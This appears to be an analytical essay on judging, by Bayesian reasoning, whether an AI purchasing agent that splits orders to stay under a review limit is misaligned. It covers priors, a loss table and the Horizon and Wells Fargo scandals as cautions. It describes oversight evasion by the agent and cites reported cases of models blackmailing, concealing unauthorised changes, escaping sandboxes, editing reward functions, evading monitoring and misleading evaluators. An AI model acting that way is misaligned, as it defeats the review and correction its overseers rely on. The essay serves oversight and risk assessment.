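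The published version, Pástor and Stambaugh (2002), reports that modest confidence in a pricing model helps an investor build portfolios with a high return for their risk. It can even make sense to hold an actively managed fund while believing that managers cannot outperform passive indexes, so whether to keep a fund is a separate question from whether its manager is skilled. A companion paper, *Mutual fund performance and seemingly unrelated assets* (Pástor and Stambaugh, 2001), shows that returns on passive assets outside the benchmark make the estimate of a fund's performance more precise, whether or not the benchmark prices those assets correctly.

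The firm has such data too. Some orders below the limit never go to review but involve other delays, such as a slow credit check on a new supplier. If the agent takes extra steps to avoid the credit check, it is probably counting days until delivery, as baseline B assumes. If the delay doesn't affect its choices, B should get less weight. Nobody suspects the agent of wanting to escape credit checks, so the firm can learn about the baseline from these orders without first deciding whether the agent wants to avoid oversight.

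Baks and colleagues treat fund managers as independent, so the investor learns nothing about one manager from another's record. Jones and Shanken, in *Mutual Fund Performance with Learning Across Funds*, object that beliefs about one fund are partly beliefs about managers as a group, and find that allowing for this can change the conclusions substantially. The independence assumption is more doubtful in the firm's case, because two copies of the same purchasing agent have much more in common than two fund managers. If baseline B turns out to be wrong for one copy, the firm should give B less weight for the other.

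### When every listed explanation is wrong

Now suppose that suppliers ship small orders first, but nobody at the firm knew this. An incentive follower that has noticed the pattern would split 17% of large orders. The agent is innocent, but neither baseline predicts 17%, and the rate for misaligned agents is closer to 17% than baseline B's rate is.

The Bayes factor favours misalignment over baseline B by about 48 to 1 after 500 orders with 85 splits, and by about 5 million to 1 after 2,000 orders with 340 splits. Averaging over the baselines does not help. Baseline A contributes almost nothing to the average, and B has a weight of only 0.2, so the averaged factor is five times higher, at about 239 after 500 orders and 26 million after 2,000.

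More data normally corrects errors, but here it makes the firm more certain of a falsehood. The statistician Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when none of the models under consideration is correct, the posterior still settles on whichever is closest to the truth. Xu and colleagues use a later form of this result to explain how an AI agent can become locked into false beliefs about its environment. The same mathematics applies when the people investigating the agent hold the false beliefs.

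"Closest" has an exact meaning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from a true rate $q$ to a predicted rate $r$ is

$$D(q \,\|\, r) = q \ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r},$$

which is the average amount of log-probability that the prediction loses on each order compared with the truth. Xu and colleagues call a set of models misspecified if even the best of them has a divergence above zero. With a true rate of 17%, the divergence is 0.0107 for baseline B and 0.0029 for the misaligned agent. The logarithm of the Bayes factor grows on average by the difference, 0.0077, with every order, so the odds against the agent rise tenfold about every 300 orders.

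The dividing line between baseline B and the misaligned agent is a rate of about 15.7%. The count will eventually make an agent look misaligned if its rate settles above this line and innocent if it settles below, whatever the agent's goals are.

Kass and Raftery recognise the worry that people sometimes accept a poor model merely because it fits better than even worse ones. One of their own examples comes close to this. To test whether episodes of high ozone in Houston had become rarer between 1974 and 1986, Raftery compared three explanations. An abrupt decrease beat a gradual one by 135 to 1, but it beat no change at all by only 2.75 to 1. Later analysis made it plausible that the measuring instruments had changed and the ozone had not, a possibility that none of the three explanations had allowed for.

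### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest repair is to let each explanation predict a distribution of rates instead of one exact rate. Under baseline B, the rate could be around 12%, with about as much confidence as 6 splits in 50 earlier orders would justify (formally, a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 44). A misaligned agent's rate could be around 20%, with the confidence that 10 splits in 50 would justify. Pástor and Stambaugh do much the same when they allow a pricing model to be somewhat wrong.

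With these spreads, 85 splits in 500 orders give a factor of about 1.7 against baseline B, compared with 48 under the exact rates. For 340 splits in 2,000 orders, the factor is still about 1.7, compared with 5 million under the exact rates. More orders still give a more precise estimate of the agent's rate, but the factor stays near 1.7 because a rate of 17% is only slightly more typical of a misaligned agent than of baseline B.

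For the original 14 splits in 100, the posterior changes little. If baseline A gets a similar spread around 5%, the factor against A falls from 102 to about 5, and the factor against B rises from 0.35 to 0.79. The average factor is then 2.4, which gives a posterior of 11%. This is reassuringly close to the earlier 8.4%, although the agreement partly reflects the choice of spreads.

The drawback is that the count alone can provide only weak evidence that an agent is misaligned. Even if an agent wanted to escape review and split exactly 20% of its orders for years, the factor against baseline B would never exceed 3.8. For stronger evidence, the firm has to look at something other than the total, such as which orders the agent splits.

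Orders may also not be independent. A week of urgent projects brings many tempting orders at once, so weekly counts vary more than the binomial formula allows, which statisticians call over-dispersion. It is common in hospital monitoring, where simple control limits can flag far too many hospitals as unusual because patients and record-keeping differ in ways the figures don't account for. In 2005, David Spiegelhalter proposed estimating the excess variation from the hospitals' own figures and widening the limits to match.

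If the variance of the agent's weekly counts is three times what independent orders would produce, a common rough correction is to divide the logarithm of the Bayes factor by three. A Bayes factor of 48 to 1 after 500 orders then shrinks to 3.6 to 1, but the 5 million to 1 after 2,000 orders is still about 170 to 1. The correction only delays the wrong answer, because the average rate under baseline B is still wrong.

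The firm should also check for excess variation before assuming it exists. Kass and Raftery describe a test on 380 games by Vinnie Johnson, a basketball player with a reputation for streaks. The evidence favored a constant underlying accuracy by nearly 60 to 1 over one that varied from game to game by about five percentage points, though it didn't exclude smaller swings. The firm can run the same test on weekly counts. But an agent that evades review only when nobody seems to be watching would also produce clusters, and a generous allowance for excess variation would hide them.

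The firm could also add a catch-all explanation to the incentive-follower side for unlisted incentives. If the catch-all has a weight of 0.1 and treats every rate as equally likely, and A and B share the remaining 0.9 in the old proportion, the averaged factor after 500 orders is about 46 instead of 239. After 2,000 orders, it is about 1.4 instead of 26 million. The catch-all's vagueness counts heavily against it at first, but because it includes the true rate, it eventually outweighs definite explanations that exclude that rate.

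After 3,000 orders, however, the factor would be 0.09, and the firm would clear the agent only because it had expected misaligned agents to split 20% of orders and this one splits 17%. An unlisted explanation might involve misaligned goals, so the misalignment hypothesis needs a catch-all too. If both catch-alls have a weight of 0.1, the factor after 3,000 orders is about 1.1, and the posterior is close to the prior. That is probably the right response to data that fit none of the listed explanations.

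Stacking chooses weights so that the combined prediction does as well as possible on new data, without assuming that one of the models is right. Yuling Yao and colleagues argued in 2018 for combining Bayesian models this way when the true process is not among them. If the firm stacks baseline B's 12% and the misaligned agent's 20%, the weights come out near 0.375 and 0.625, because that mixture predicts 17%, and they stay there however many orders come in. This gives the firm a good forecast of how many orders the agent will split next month, but the 0.625 is only a weight for blending two predictions and can't be read as a probability of misalignment.

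### Seeing the failure coming

A Bayes factor only compares explanations with one another, so it can't show whether all of them fit the data badly. The firm has to check each one separately. For 2,000 orders, baseline B predicts 240 splits, give or take about 15, and the misalignment explanation predicts 400, give or take about 18. The actual number is 340, so both predictions are off by more than three times their margins, and a Bayes factor of 5 million between them shouldn't persuade the firm that either explanation is right.

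Kass and Raftery note that many Bayesians find such checks useful for guiding the search for a better model, even though the checks don't provide an alternative. They also report that Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor, thought one should not abandon a model until a better one exists. The firm can respect both points by keeping baseline B as a working guess while refusing to quote a posterior until someone has looked for the missing incentive.

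Unfortunately, this warning comes late. After 500 orders, the averaged factor would already be 239, and misalignment would still seem to fit the data tolerably well. The 85 splits are well above what baseline B predicts but only moderately below the 100 expected from a misaligned agent.

Past data can show that the firm's list of baselines is incomplete before the firm examines the agent. Until the firm had an agent, human buyers placed its orders under the same review limit and with the same targets for price and delivery. If they also split 17% of large orders, the list is incomplete, because neither baseline would have predicted it. The comparison is imperfect, since the buyers may have had motives of their own, such as a dislike of paperwork, but it is still safer than fitting a baseline to the agent's own history.

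The firm can also check which suppliers the split orders go to. If suppliers that ship small orders first explain the 17%, the splits will be concentrated at those suppliers and rare elsewhere. Neither baseline predicts that pattern, and an agent that only wanted to escape review would have no reason to produce it. A few dozen split orders may be enough to see the pattern, long before the firm could tell from the total that anything is wrong.

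## Setting the prior probability that the agent is misaligned

The posterior depends heavily on the firm's prior of 5%. With the same 14 splits and the same averaged baselines, a prior of 1% would give a posterior of 1.7%, and a prior of 20% would give 30%. The firm can't estimate the prior from the order log, and every other source it might use is biased in some way.

### What the prior is about

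The firm has to specify which agent its prior is about, which kind of misaligned goal, and which evidence it leaves out.

The prior applies to the model the firm bought, not to AI systems in general or to the agent's conduct on a single order. All copies of a model come from the same training, so if one has misaligned goals, the others probably do too. The rate of bad behaviour is therefore not the prior, because an agent that tampers with its records in one run out of 1,000 may have the same goal in all 1,000 and act on it only when it has an opportunity.

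The prior depends just as much on the kind of misalignment. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines scheming as performing well in training largely as a strategy for gaining power later. A reckless agent has no such plan, but it accepts harm in order to finish its task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's security-test incidents partly to its models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which earlier system cards had already described. An agent built on such a model is quite likely to be somewhat reckless, whatever the probability that it is scheming.

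Suppose the firm assigns a 1% probability that its agent wants to escape review and a 4% probability that it merely cares too much about speed. A reckless agent might split 15% of large orders, made up of the 12% where splitting improves its score under baseline B and a few more where it saves a little time but does worse in some other way. The 14 splits then raise the probability of misalignment from 5% to about 20%, nearly all of it from recklessness. If the firm had used only the 1% from the debate about scheming as its prior, it would have arrived at 1.7% and overlooked recklessness, the more likely problem.

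The opposite mistake is to treat a record of recklessness as evidence that the agent hides from its overseers. Lynch and colleagues similarly distinguish helping a user do something harmful from acting against the user's instructions. An agent that readily helps with fraud won't necessarily evade its own user's controls.

Finally, the prior must leave out the splits. If someone raises the prior from 5% to 8.4% because of the splits and then applies the Bayes factor of 1.7, they count the splits twice and get a posterior of 14%.

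### Past cases

Investigators usually open a case because they have seen something alarming, so the share of investigated cases that turn out to involve misaligned goals estimates the probability of misalignment after a deviation has been seen. A firm that uses this share as its prior and then updates on the deviation counts the same evidence twice.

The share of misaligned cases in published reports is also unreliable. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 odd behaviours come from misaligned goals, and that researchers write up 40% of those but only 4% of the harmless ones. The published reports then cover 20 misaligned cases and 38 harmless ones, so about a third of the published cases are misaligned, compared with 5% of all cases.

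Collections of solved cases are biased the other way, toward benign explanations. An investigator can confirm that confusion caused a behaviour by clarifying the instruction and seeing the behaviour stop. No experiment confirms a misaligned goal as clearly, so cases of misalignment tend to stay unsolved. This is another reason not to infer a base rate from the ten benign explanations in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*.

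Failure rates from staged tests are even less suitable as priors. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario, whose designers had deliberately left it few alternatives. In a newer research scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and concealed 11 of them. According to Exame, the researchers warn that 20 runs per model, in scenarios selected to find failures, can't support a general safety ranking.

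Searching ordinary records avoids staged scenarios, but the resulting rate depends on which records are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed a model could have reached the internet during a security test. The scan found three incidents, or 1 per 47,000 transcripts, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found nothing else as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about 1 in 120 million. That is about 2,500 times lower than the first rate, mostly because the larger search included so many transcripts in which such an incident could not have happened.

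### Audits before release

Developers test models before releasing them, and a clean result should lower the prior. It should lower the prior on scheming less than the prior on recklessness, because a scheming agent has a reason to behave well for an auditor, while a reckless one has no particular reason to.

Suppose that 80 of 1,000 models are reckless, 20 are schemers and 900 are neither, and that an audit catches 90% of the reckless models but only 10% of the schemers. Of the 926 models that pass, 8 are reckless and 18 are schemers. The share of misaligned models has fallen from 10% to 2.8%, but the share of schemers has fallen only from 2% to 1.9%.

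Auditors also look for failures they already know about. According to Exame, Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the blackmail test could have influenced the clean results of several later Claude models. A released model has not necessarily passed every test, since Anthropic described recklessness in the system cards of models it went on to release. The firm should therefore read what the auditors found and not treat release as a clean result.

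### Risk reports and their reviews

Developers' risk reports are easy to misread, though they look like the most authoritative source. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

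Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, focuses more on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, in which Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of its test environment. When several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival.

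None of these ratings is a probability that a model is misaligned. The probability of a catastrophe from misalignment is roughly the probability that the model is misaligned, times the probability that a misaligned model attempts something catastrophic, times the probability that nobody stops it. The product is 3 in 100,000 if those probabilities are 30%, 0.1% and 10%, and also if they are 0.3%, 10% and 10%, although misalignment is a hundred times less likely in the second case. A rating can also be higher because the model is more capable or its safeguards are weaker, even if the model's goals haven't changed.

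The ratings cover some things that the firm's prior should exclude. When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6, it counted "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations as one of three possible causes of harm, alongside persistent and occasional pursuit of dangerous goals. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that "expected harm from known misalignment is low", which presupposes that some misalignment is already known. A firm worried about a purchasing limit may care a good deal about misalignment that would never cause a catastrophe.

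Another of the August claims, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", is closer to a prior. Anthropic supports it with experience of earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned models, details of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

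That is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent. If each is three times as probable from a sound model as from a misaligned one, together they divide the odds of misalignment by 81. But if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to produce all four anyway, they divide the odds by only 9. Anthropic recognises the danger, since the first limitation it lists is that its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes.

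Outside reviews should correct for a developer's interest in a good rating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published one in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. Reviewers who see only a company's report can check whether its conclusions follow, but they can't easily tell what it left out.

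METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, METR found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had extensive non-public data for its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Still, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can serve as a check on Anthropic while it relies on the company's cooperation.

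### Arguments about training

Where there is little empirical evidence, theoretical estimates can inform the prior. In the best-known one, from 2023, Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, aware of its own situation, and trained with the standard methods of the time on diverse, long-horizon, real-world tasks. Carlsmith called this a "rough stab" at quantifying a personal view and wrote that scheming is far from the only concern. For instance, a model whose only goal is reward on its current task can also fake good behaviour.

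In August 2026 Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that particular models it had already tested had severe, pervasive misalignment of any kind that testing had missed. Carlsmith's 25% is for power-seeking alone, in a hypothetical model, so Anthropic's judgment is not a downward revision of it. Anthropic also gives no number. Carlsmith's figure may not represent informed opinion, because people who write at length about a danger are not a random sample of those who know about it. The firm might use the 25% to ask whether its own prior on scheming is too small for a highly capable agent, but it can't use the figure as a prior for recklessness.

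### When flawed training produces misaligned goals

Evidence of an incentive flaw in the firm's own scoring rule counts against a misaligned goal, and vice versa, provided the agent does not go on learning from its scores. The agent encountered that rule only after training, so the rule can't have shaped its goals. The same reasoning does not apply to incentive flaws in training, because they may have shaped the agent's goals.

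In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had problems such as broken tasks, misconfigurations or openings for reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. The company then trained a model on 80 of its real environments in which it had seen reward hacking or judged it possible. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that, in simulations, this model tried to break out of its isolated environment, attacked internal systems and outside infrastructure, altered its own reward function and evaded safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's released models did anything comparably dangerous.

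The comparison with the untrained copy is fairly convincing evidence that the flawed environments caused the change. It is much weaker evidence about an ordinary model, whose training mixes such environments with many sound ones. Anthropic concludes only that substantial reward hacking in training can teach a model to take long, potentially harmful routes to finishing a task, and it does not regard this as the only cause of misalignment.

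To see what this does to the firm's calculation, imagine 1,000 agents like the one it bought:

| | Training rewarded speed by any means | Training did not |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive followers | 190 | 760 |
| Misaligned agents | 30 | 20 |

Incentive followers in the left column count every day until delivery, as baseline B assumes, and those in the right column behave as baseline A predicts. The totals match the firm's earlier assumptions that 5% of agents are misaligned and 20% of incentive followers behave as B assumes, so the posterior after 14 splits is still 8.4%.

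If the developer discloses that it rewarded speed achieved by any means, only the left column remains. Baseline B is then certain for an incentive follower, so the Bayes factor falls to 0.35. But the prior rises to 30 in 220, or 13.6%, and the posterior is 5.3%. Someone who treated the two explanations as independent would have kept the prior at 5% and arrived at a posterior of 1.8%. The disclosure helps the agent's case, but by much less than that figure implies. If 40 of the 50 misaligned agents belonged in the left column instead of 30, the posterior would be 6.9%. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the left column should hold more than its proportional share of misaligned agents, but the firm can't use it to choose between 30 and 40.

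### How high the prior has to be

The firm may not need an exact prior. Suppose that, given how much harm each mistake would do, the best action changes once the posterior reaches 6%, or odds of 6 to 94. Dividing these odds by the Bayes factor gives the prior odds at which the firm should switch actions.

| Baseline | Bayes factor for 14 splits | Break-even prior |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 102 | about 0.06% |
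| A and B averaged | 1.7 | 3.6% |
| B alone | 0.35 | 15% |

If the firm trusted baseline A completely, a prior of 1 in 1,600 would be enough, and a lower one would be hard to defend for an agent the firm knows little about. If it trusted B completely, it would need strong independent grounds for suspicion. With the averaged baselines, the firm only has to decide whether its prior is above or below 3.6%, which is easier than defending exactly 5%. But 5% is close enough to 3.6% that reasonable people could disagree about whether the prior is above the threshold.

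The break-even prior also depends on how often the firm expects a misaligned agent to split large orders. With the averaged baselines, the break-even prior is 1.1% if the agent would split 15% of them and 29% if it would split 25%. The firm should decide what kind of misalignment it suspects before debating how probable it is.

### How sceptical to be

The best reason for a low prior is that a higher one would produce many false alarms if misaligned agents are rare. If 1 agent in 1,000 is misaligned, a Bayes factor of 102 gives a posterior of only 9%. A firm that replaced the agent after every such signal would replace about ten incentive followers for each misaligned agent, and would leave the scoring rule unchanged each time. Sceptics can also point out that strange-looking actions have often turned out to have ordinary explanations.

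However, a clean history is weak evidence when the agents might be able to hide misalignment. It also comes from earlier models, and Anthropic lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A very low prior can also become impossible to revise. At a prior of 1 in 100,000, the firm would need a Bayes factor of more than 6,000 to reach the threshold, but a weight of 0.2 on baseline B caps the averaged factor at about 1.8. A sceptic with such a prior should name some other evidence that would change their mind.

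A low prior does not in itself justify doing nothing, either, as the sceptical fund investors in the study by Baks and colleagues illustrate.

Much of this disagreement disappears once people say which kind of misalignment they mean. It is defensible to doubt that a purchasing agent is scheming, because the main arguments for a high prior are theoretical and concern more capable models. But if the developer has described recklessness in its own models, scepticism about that is much harder to defend.

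### Writing it down first

The firm should record its prior, like its baseline weights, before anyone looks at the splits. Anyone who knows the count can work out that the break-even prior is 3.6%. A manager who wants to replace the agent will then find 5% reasonable, while one who wants to keep it will prefer 3%, and both will be able to cite sources. This can happen without dishonesty, because knowing about the splits makes some past cases seem more relevant than others.

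The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly sets out "prior expectations", based on experience with earlier models and on training incentives, before the alignment assessment. The order of the chapters doesn't prove that Anthropic formed its expectations first, so a firm should also date its own record. The record should include a separate probability for each kind of misalignment, the source of each probability, and how often the firm expects each kind of agent to split orders.

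If the splits are already common knowledge, the firm can ask for a prior from someone who hasn't heard about them and who sees the developer's documents but not the order log. It can also ask its own staff for a prior on another agent built on the same model but doing different work. They will struggle to justify a much higher prior for the purchasing agent unless they can name a reason other than the 14 splits.

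## Putting a cost on each mistake and finding the threshold for action

At a posterior of 8.4%, the purchasing agent is probably an incentive follower, but whether the firm should keep it depends on what each mistake would cost.

### The loss table

Suppose that repairing the incentive costs $10,000. For that, the firm rewrites the score so that time in review no longer counts against the agent, and adds a rule that split orders count towards the limit. Replacing the agent costs $60,000. An incentive flaw that stays in place costs $40,000 in bad purchases that nobody checked, and a misaligned agent that stays in place costs $1 million. In thousands of dollars, with $p$ for the posterior probability of misalignment, the losses are:

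| Action | Incentive follower, flawed score | Misaligned agent, sound score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 1,000 | $40 + 960p$ |
| Repair the incentive only | 10 | 1,010 | $10 + 1{,}000p$ |
| Do both | 70 | 70 | $70$ |
| Replace the agent only | 100 | 60 | $100 - 40p$ |

Repairing the incentive alone is cheaper than doing both when $10 + 1{,}000p < 70$, which means $p$ is below 6%. Replacing the agent alone is cheaper than doing both when $100 - 40p < 70$, which means $p$ is above 75%. Between 6% and 75%, the firm should do both. Doing nothing is never the cheapest action because the table only covers cases in which something is wrong. If the splits might be harmless, the firm would need to add a column for that case, in which doing nothing costs nothing.

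The posterior was 1.8% with baseline B alone, 8.4% with the average of the two baselines and 84% with baseline A alone. These three figures lead to three different actions:

| Expected loss (thousands of dollars) | $p$ = 1.8% | $p$ = 8.4% | $p$ = 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the incentive only | **28** | 94 | 850 |
| Do both | 70 | **70** | 70 |
| Replace the agent only | 99 | 97 | **66** |

The middle column also shows the extra expected loss from relying on one baseline and ignoring the other. If 8.4% is the right posterior, a firm that trusts B repairs only the score, and its expected loss is 24 higher than necessary. A firm that trusts A replaces only the agent, and its expected loss is 27 higher than necessary.

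### When both causes are present

The table leaves out the case in which both causes are present. Repairing the incentive alone then costs 1,010, because the misaligned agent stays. Replacing the agent alone costs 100, because the next agent is scored the same way. Doing both costs 70, as it does in every other case.

Once the firm allows for this possibility, it has two separate decisions to make. It should repair the incentive if the probability of a flaw times 40 exceeds 10, that is, if a flaw is more than 25% likely. It should replace the agent if the probability of misalignment times 1,000 exceeds 60. The 75% threshold comes from the repair rule, because when the two causes exclude each other, a 75% probability of misalignment leaves 25% for a flaw.

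Replacing the agent alone is rarely the cheapest action. At a posterior of 84%, it stops being the cheapest if there is an 11% chance that a misaligned agent is also working under a flawed score. The firm in the example takes points off for late deliveries and may never have forbidden splitting, so its score is probably flawed whatever the agent's goals are. Replacing the agent alone makes sense only for a firm that has examined its score and instructions and found them sound. Even then, it saves less than $4,000 compared with replacing the agent and fixing the score.

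### What a false alarm costs

If a false alarm leads the firm to replace the agent and leave the score alone, the firm pays 100 instead of the 10 a repair would have cost, so the mistake costs 90. Missed misalignment costs 1,010 instead of the 60 a replacement would have cost, a difference of 950. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) notes that the best threshold for such a decision depends on the ratio of the two error costs and the ratio of the priors. If the firm could afford only one remedy, it should replace the agent when the Bayes factor exceeds $(90/950) \times 19$, or about 1.8. The averaged factor is 1.7, just below this threshold, so the firm should keep the agent, though it should replace it if it could afford both remedies.

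The figure of 90 applies only if the firm makes the mistake once. If the next agent also splits orders and the firm replaces that one too, it pays another 60 and still has the flaw. After three replacements, it has spent 180 on a fault it could have repaired for 10.

A false alarm also removes a useful system. If the old agent would have saved the firm 50 more than its successor will, replacement costs 110 in total, and the lower threshold rises from 6% to 11%.

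People who have heard one false alarm also tend to discount the next. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a pattern of sensationalism about AI behaviour makes later, genuine cases less credible. Suppose the firm has a 10% chance of receiving a genuine warning later, and a false alarm now makes its managers 20 percentage points more likely to ignore it. Ignoring it would cost 950, so the false alarm adds 19 to the expected cost (0.1 × 0.2 × 950) and raises the lower threshold to about 7.8%. The firm can avoid most of this added cost by describing the replacement as a precaution, which is accurate at a probability of 8.4%, rather than announcing that it has caught a misaligned agent.

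A developer may respond to a false alarm by penalising the splits in further training. But if late deliveries still lose points, the agent still gains as much from avoiding review, and it may learn to do so in a way the order log doesn't record, such as asking the supplier to add goods after approval. Splits would then fall to zero and the training would appear to have worked, but the flaw in the scoring would remain and the firm would have lost the evidence of it. For the same reason, penalising the splits is no safer if the agent is misaligned.

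### What missed misalignment costs

The million dollars is the least certain figure in the table. It depends on what the agent can reach, how many copies are running and how long the firm takes to notice.

Firms tend to give an agent more access once they have cleared it of misalignment. A firm that has traced the splits to the score, repaired it and seen the splits stop may well let the agent pay invoices too. If this raises the possible loss to $3 million while replacement still costs $60,000, the lower threshold falls to 2%. The firm should therefore redo the calculation before it extends the agent's powers, even if nothing new has happened.

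Running more copies of an agent multiplies the harm, but it can also multiply the cost of replacement. If five divisions each run the agent and every copy costs 60 to replace, the firm weighs a replacement cost of 300 against a harm of 5,000, and the threshold is still 6%. More realistically, part of the cost is fixed, because the firm has to choose and check a new agent only once. With a fixed cost of 40 and another 20 per copy, replacing all five costs 140 and the threshold falls to 2.8%.

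The threshold is higher if the firm would eventually notice the problem anyway, because the agent then has less time to do harm. Suppose the million builds up evenly over two years, but an audit would expose the agent after six months. The loss is then 250,000 and the threshold 24%. This applies only to harm that builds up slowly. An agent could send confidential bids to a competitor in the first week, and the firm couldn't recall them, whereas it can usually reinstall an agent it has wrongly replaced.

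Different kinds of misalignment also cost different amounts. When the firm's prior included recklessness, the posterior probability of misalignment was about 20%, nearly all of it for a reckless agent. The firm should multiply the probability of each kind by its own loss, add the products and compare the sum with 60. If an agent that wants to escape review costs 1,000, replacement is worthwhile if a reckless one would cost more than about 240. A firm that used 1,000 for both kinds would be far too quick to replace an agent that was only reckless.

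### How the figures move the thresholds

The lower threshold is the cost of replacement divided by the loss from leaving a misaligned agent in place. The upper threshold is one minus the ratio of the repair cost to the loss from leaving a flaw in place. Each threshold depends only on its own two figures, so people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still agree on when to repair the score.

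| Change to the example | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Cheapest action at 8.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | Do both |
| Replacing the agent costs 120 | 12% | 75% | Repair only |
| A misaligned agent left in place costs 200 | 30% | 75% | Repair only |
| A misaligned agent left in place costs 10,000 | 0.6% | 75% | Do both |
| Repairing the incentive costs 20 | 6% | 50% | Do both |
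| A flaw left in place costs 400 | 6% | 97.5% | Do both |

If the loss were $10 million, even the 1.8% from baseline B would justify replacing the agent, and much of the argument over baselines would not affect the decision. At 8.4%, the firm only has to judge whether a misaligned agent would cost more than about $714,000 ($60,000 divided by 0.084), without estimating the exact harm.

The table treats the new agent as sound, so its thresholds of 6% and 75% apply to a firm that has good reason to trust the replacement. However, the firm gave its present agent a 5% prior probability of misalignment before seeing any evidence. If the new agent deserves the same prior, replacement carries an additional expected loss of 50, and the lower threshold rises to 11%. The firm would then do better to keep its present agent, whose probability of misalignment is 8.4%. Replacement is worthwhile only if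 the present agent is at least 6 percentage points more likely to be misaligned than its successor. Another copy of the same model would therefore not be a useful replacement. Returning to human buyers would avoid the problem but be more expensive.

### A baseline nobody was allowed to doubt

The British Post Office raised false alarms for more than a decade. From about September 1999, its branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, to calculate how much money each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch under contract. Horizon's figure was the baseline, and the shortfall was the deviation.

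The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report (2025) finds that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon's launch that it could show losses that did not exist. Sub-postmasters began to complain almost as soon as it was introduced. Some Post Office employees also knew about the errors or should have known, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". In England and Wales, it prosecuted people based on that data until the autumn of 2013, claiming that only theft, fraud or false accounting could explain the shortfalls.

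The inquiry estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. Another 50 to 60 were prosecuted but not convicted. About 10,000 people are eligible for compensation, including many whom the Post Office never prosecuted but held liable for imaginary losses. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry makes no definite finding on what caused these deaths but considers the link a real possibility. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that 236 people went to prison and that compensation awarded by June 2025 exceeded £1 billion.

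The inquiry acknowledges that some shortfalls were real, because sub-postmasters and their staff made ordinary mistakes. But removing a sub-postmaster did not fix the software, which the successor also had to use. The system that replaced Horizon in 2010 also produced false gains and losses.

Anyone who took the convictions as confirmation could have been misled. Many of the accused were charged with both theft and false accounting, and the inquiry has little doubt that lawyers advised many of them to admit false accounting, the lesser offence, which was less likely to mean prison. A guilty plea made on that advice is weak evidence that any money was missing. Knowles and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which people who run a system and already believe that cheats are common take a high number of detected cheats as proof that the system works.

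Replacing a purchasing agent causes no comparable human suffering, so the firm can't use Horizon to estimate the size of its own losses. But the way the error lasted is still relevant. It came to light because the accused protested, organised and went to court, about 555 of them in a single group action. An agent that a firm has wrongly replaced won't sue, so the firm has to arrange for someone else to challenge the baseline.

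### Dismissing staff and keeping the targets

Employees at the American bank Wells Fargo really did open accounts that customers had not authorised, as many as 2.1 million by the estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016. It announced the end of the sales targets only in September 2016, after paying $185 million to settle with the authorities.

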